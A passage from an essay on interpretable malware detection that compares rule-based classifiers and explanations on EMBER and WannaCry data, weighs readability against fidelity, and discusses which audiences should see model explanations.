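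| 25 | 93%, 42,175 terms | 84%, 225 terms | 73%, 20 terms |

The text describes the tailored rules as less complex than the standard ones. If the numbers printed on the chart follow the order of its legend, this is true only with five statements, and with 25 the tailored rule is more than ten times as long as the standard one.

No rule in this comparison is both short and fully faithful to the network. A rule with 20 terms is short enough to read but disagrees with the network on 27% of files. The raw rule agrees much more often, but its 42,175 terms are too many for anyone to read. Rudin's objection to separate explanations therefore applies here too, even though Anthony and colleagues call the network explainable by design. The comparison also used 25,000 files and at most 25 statements, so it does not show that a readable rule can match the accuracy of the network that uses 1,000 statements.

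### Rules that are the classifier

Other systems avoid this problem because the logical rule itself makes the decision. *On the Prospects of EL and ELU Concept Learners*, by Demovič, Švec and colleagues, compares six programs that learn such rules from EMBER data. On mixed malware, their average accuracy ranged from 63% to 75%, and they wrongly flagged between 18% and 61% of harmless files. Their accuracy was higher on WannaCry, a single ransomware family, ranging from 80% to 94%.

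One of the WannaCry rules requires only that a program can create files and contains file paths. Anyone can read this rule, but it also fits much ordinary software. On average, the rules from that learner caught 83% of the WannaCry files and flagged 17% of the harmless ones.

The most accurate learner produced almost no false alarms, but its rule was harder to follow. Among other conditions, it requires that the program create a file and perform at most one of eight listed actions. Creating a file is one of the eight, so the rule excludes the other seven, but the reader has to work this out. Demovič and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of condition is harder to interpret. They also state that all the learned rules are "immediately well interpretable to malware experts", but did not test this with any experts.

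*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case for RIPPER, an older method that builds a list of if-then rules. The paper argues that analysts need readable conditions to check a result and attribute an attack to a known family.

### What a readable rule gives an analyst

Anthony and colleagues asked one security expert to comment on a few of their rules. The expert thought all of them gave meaningful reasons to suspect malware, and took the rule about high entropy and missing debug information to mean that the file was probably packed, with its code compressed or encrypted. This makes the rule more plausible, but one expert's comments cannot show that the rule helps analysts work faster or make better decisions.

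The rule gives the analyst a first step, unpacking the file, but does not show whether the program steals passwords, encrypts documents or does nothing harmful. However readable the rule is, the semantic capacity of the features limits the explanation. A developer may get more from the same rule by counting how many harmless programs are also packed and lack debug information. A readable rule built on poor features is therefore more useful for checking the model than for understanding an attack. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, makes the general point that a transparent model does not automatically meet its reader's needs.

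Richer features could make the same rule useful to both readers. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini, Google's language model, reads reports of how malware samples behave and writes a detection rule for each important behaviour. From 4,307 samples, it produced 13,998 rules, many of which detect the same behaviour.

A developer can run each rule on harmless software to find the ones that cause false alarms. An analyst only needs to read the rules that match the flagged file, and the number of matches indicates how strong the evidence is that the file is malicious. Rudin points out that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small.

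Rules can also add context that the classifier lacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a detector of unusual logins with a false-positive rate of 28%, or 280 million suspicious logins. After they added rules that recognised company proxies, mobile networks and likely travel, the rate fell below 0.001%. An analyst can understand and check a reason such as "the user is travelling". The rules need maintenance, though, because outdated ones can increase false alarms.

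### Who should see which version

Explanations can help attackers and reveal how a vendor's product works. Rudin doubts that secrecy is a good defence, since people who try to improve a well-designed credit score should become more creditworthy. This argument does not apply to malware, because an attacker can change a file to get a better score without making it less harmful.

Developers should therefore have access to the full list of features and weights, and analysts in the same organisation could consult it when they need to question a verdict. Outside customers could receive the summary of behaviour and a note of how much it leaves out. One manager in the practitioner interviews suggested basing each customer's level of access on how much the vendor trusts them. Limiting what customers learn is harder with a short, readable model, because a few explanations may reveal most of its rules.
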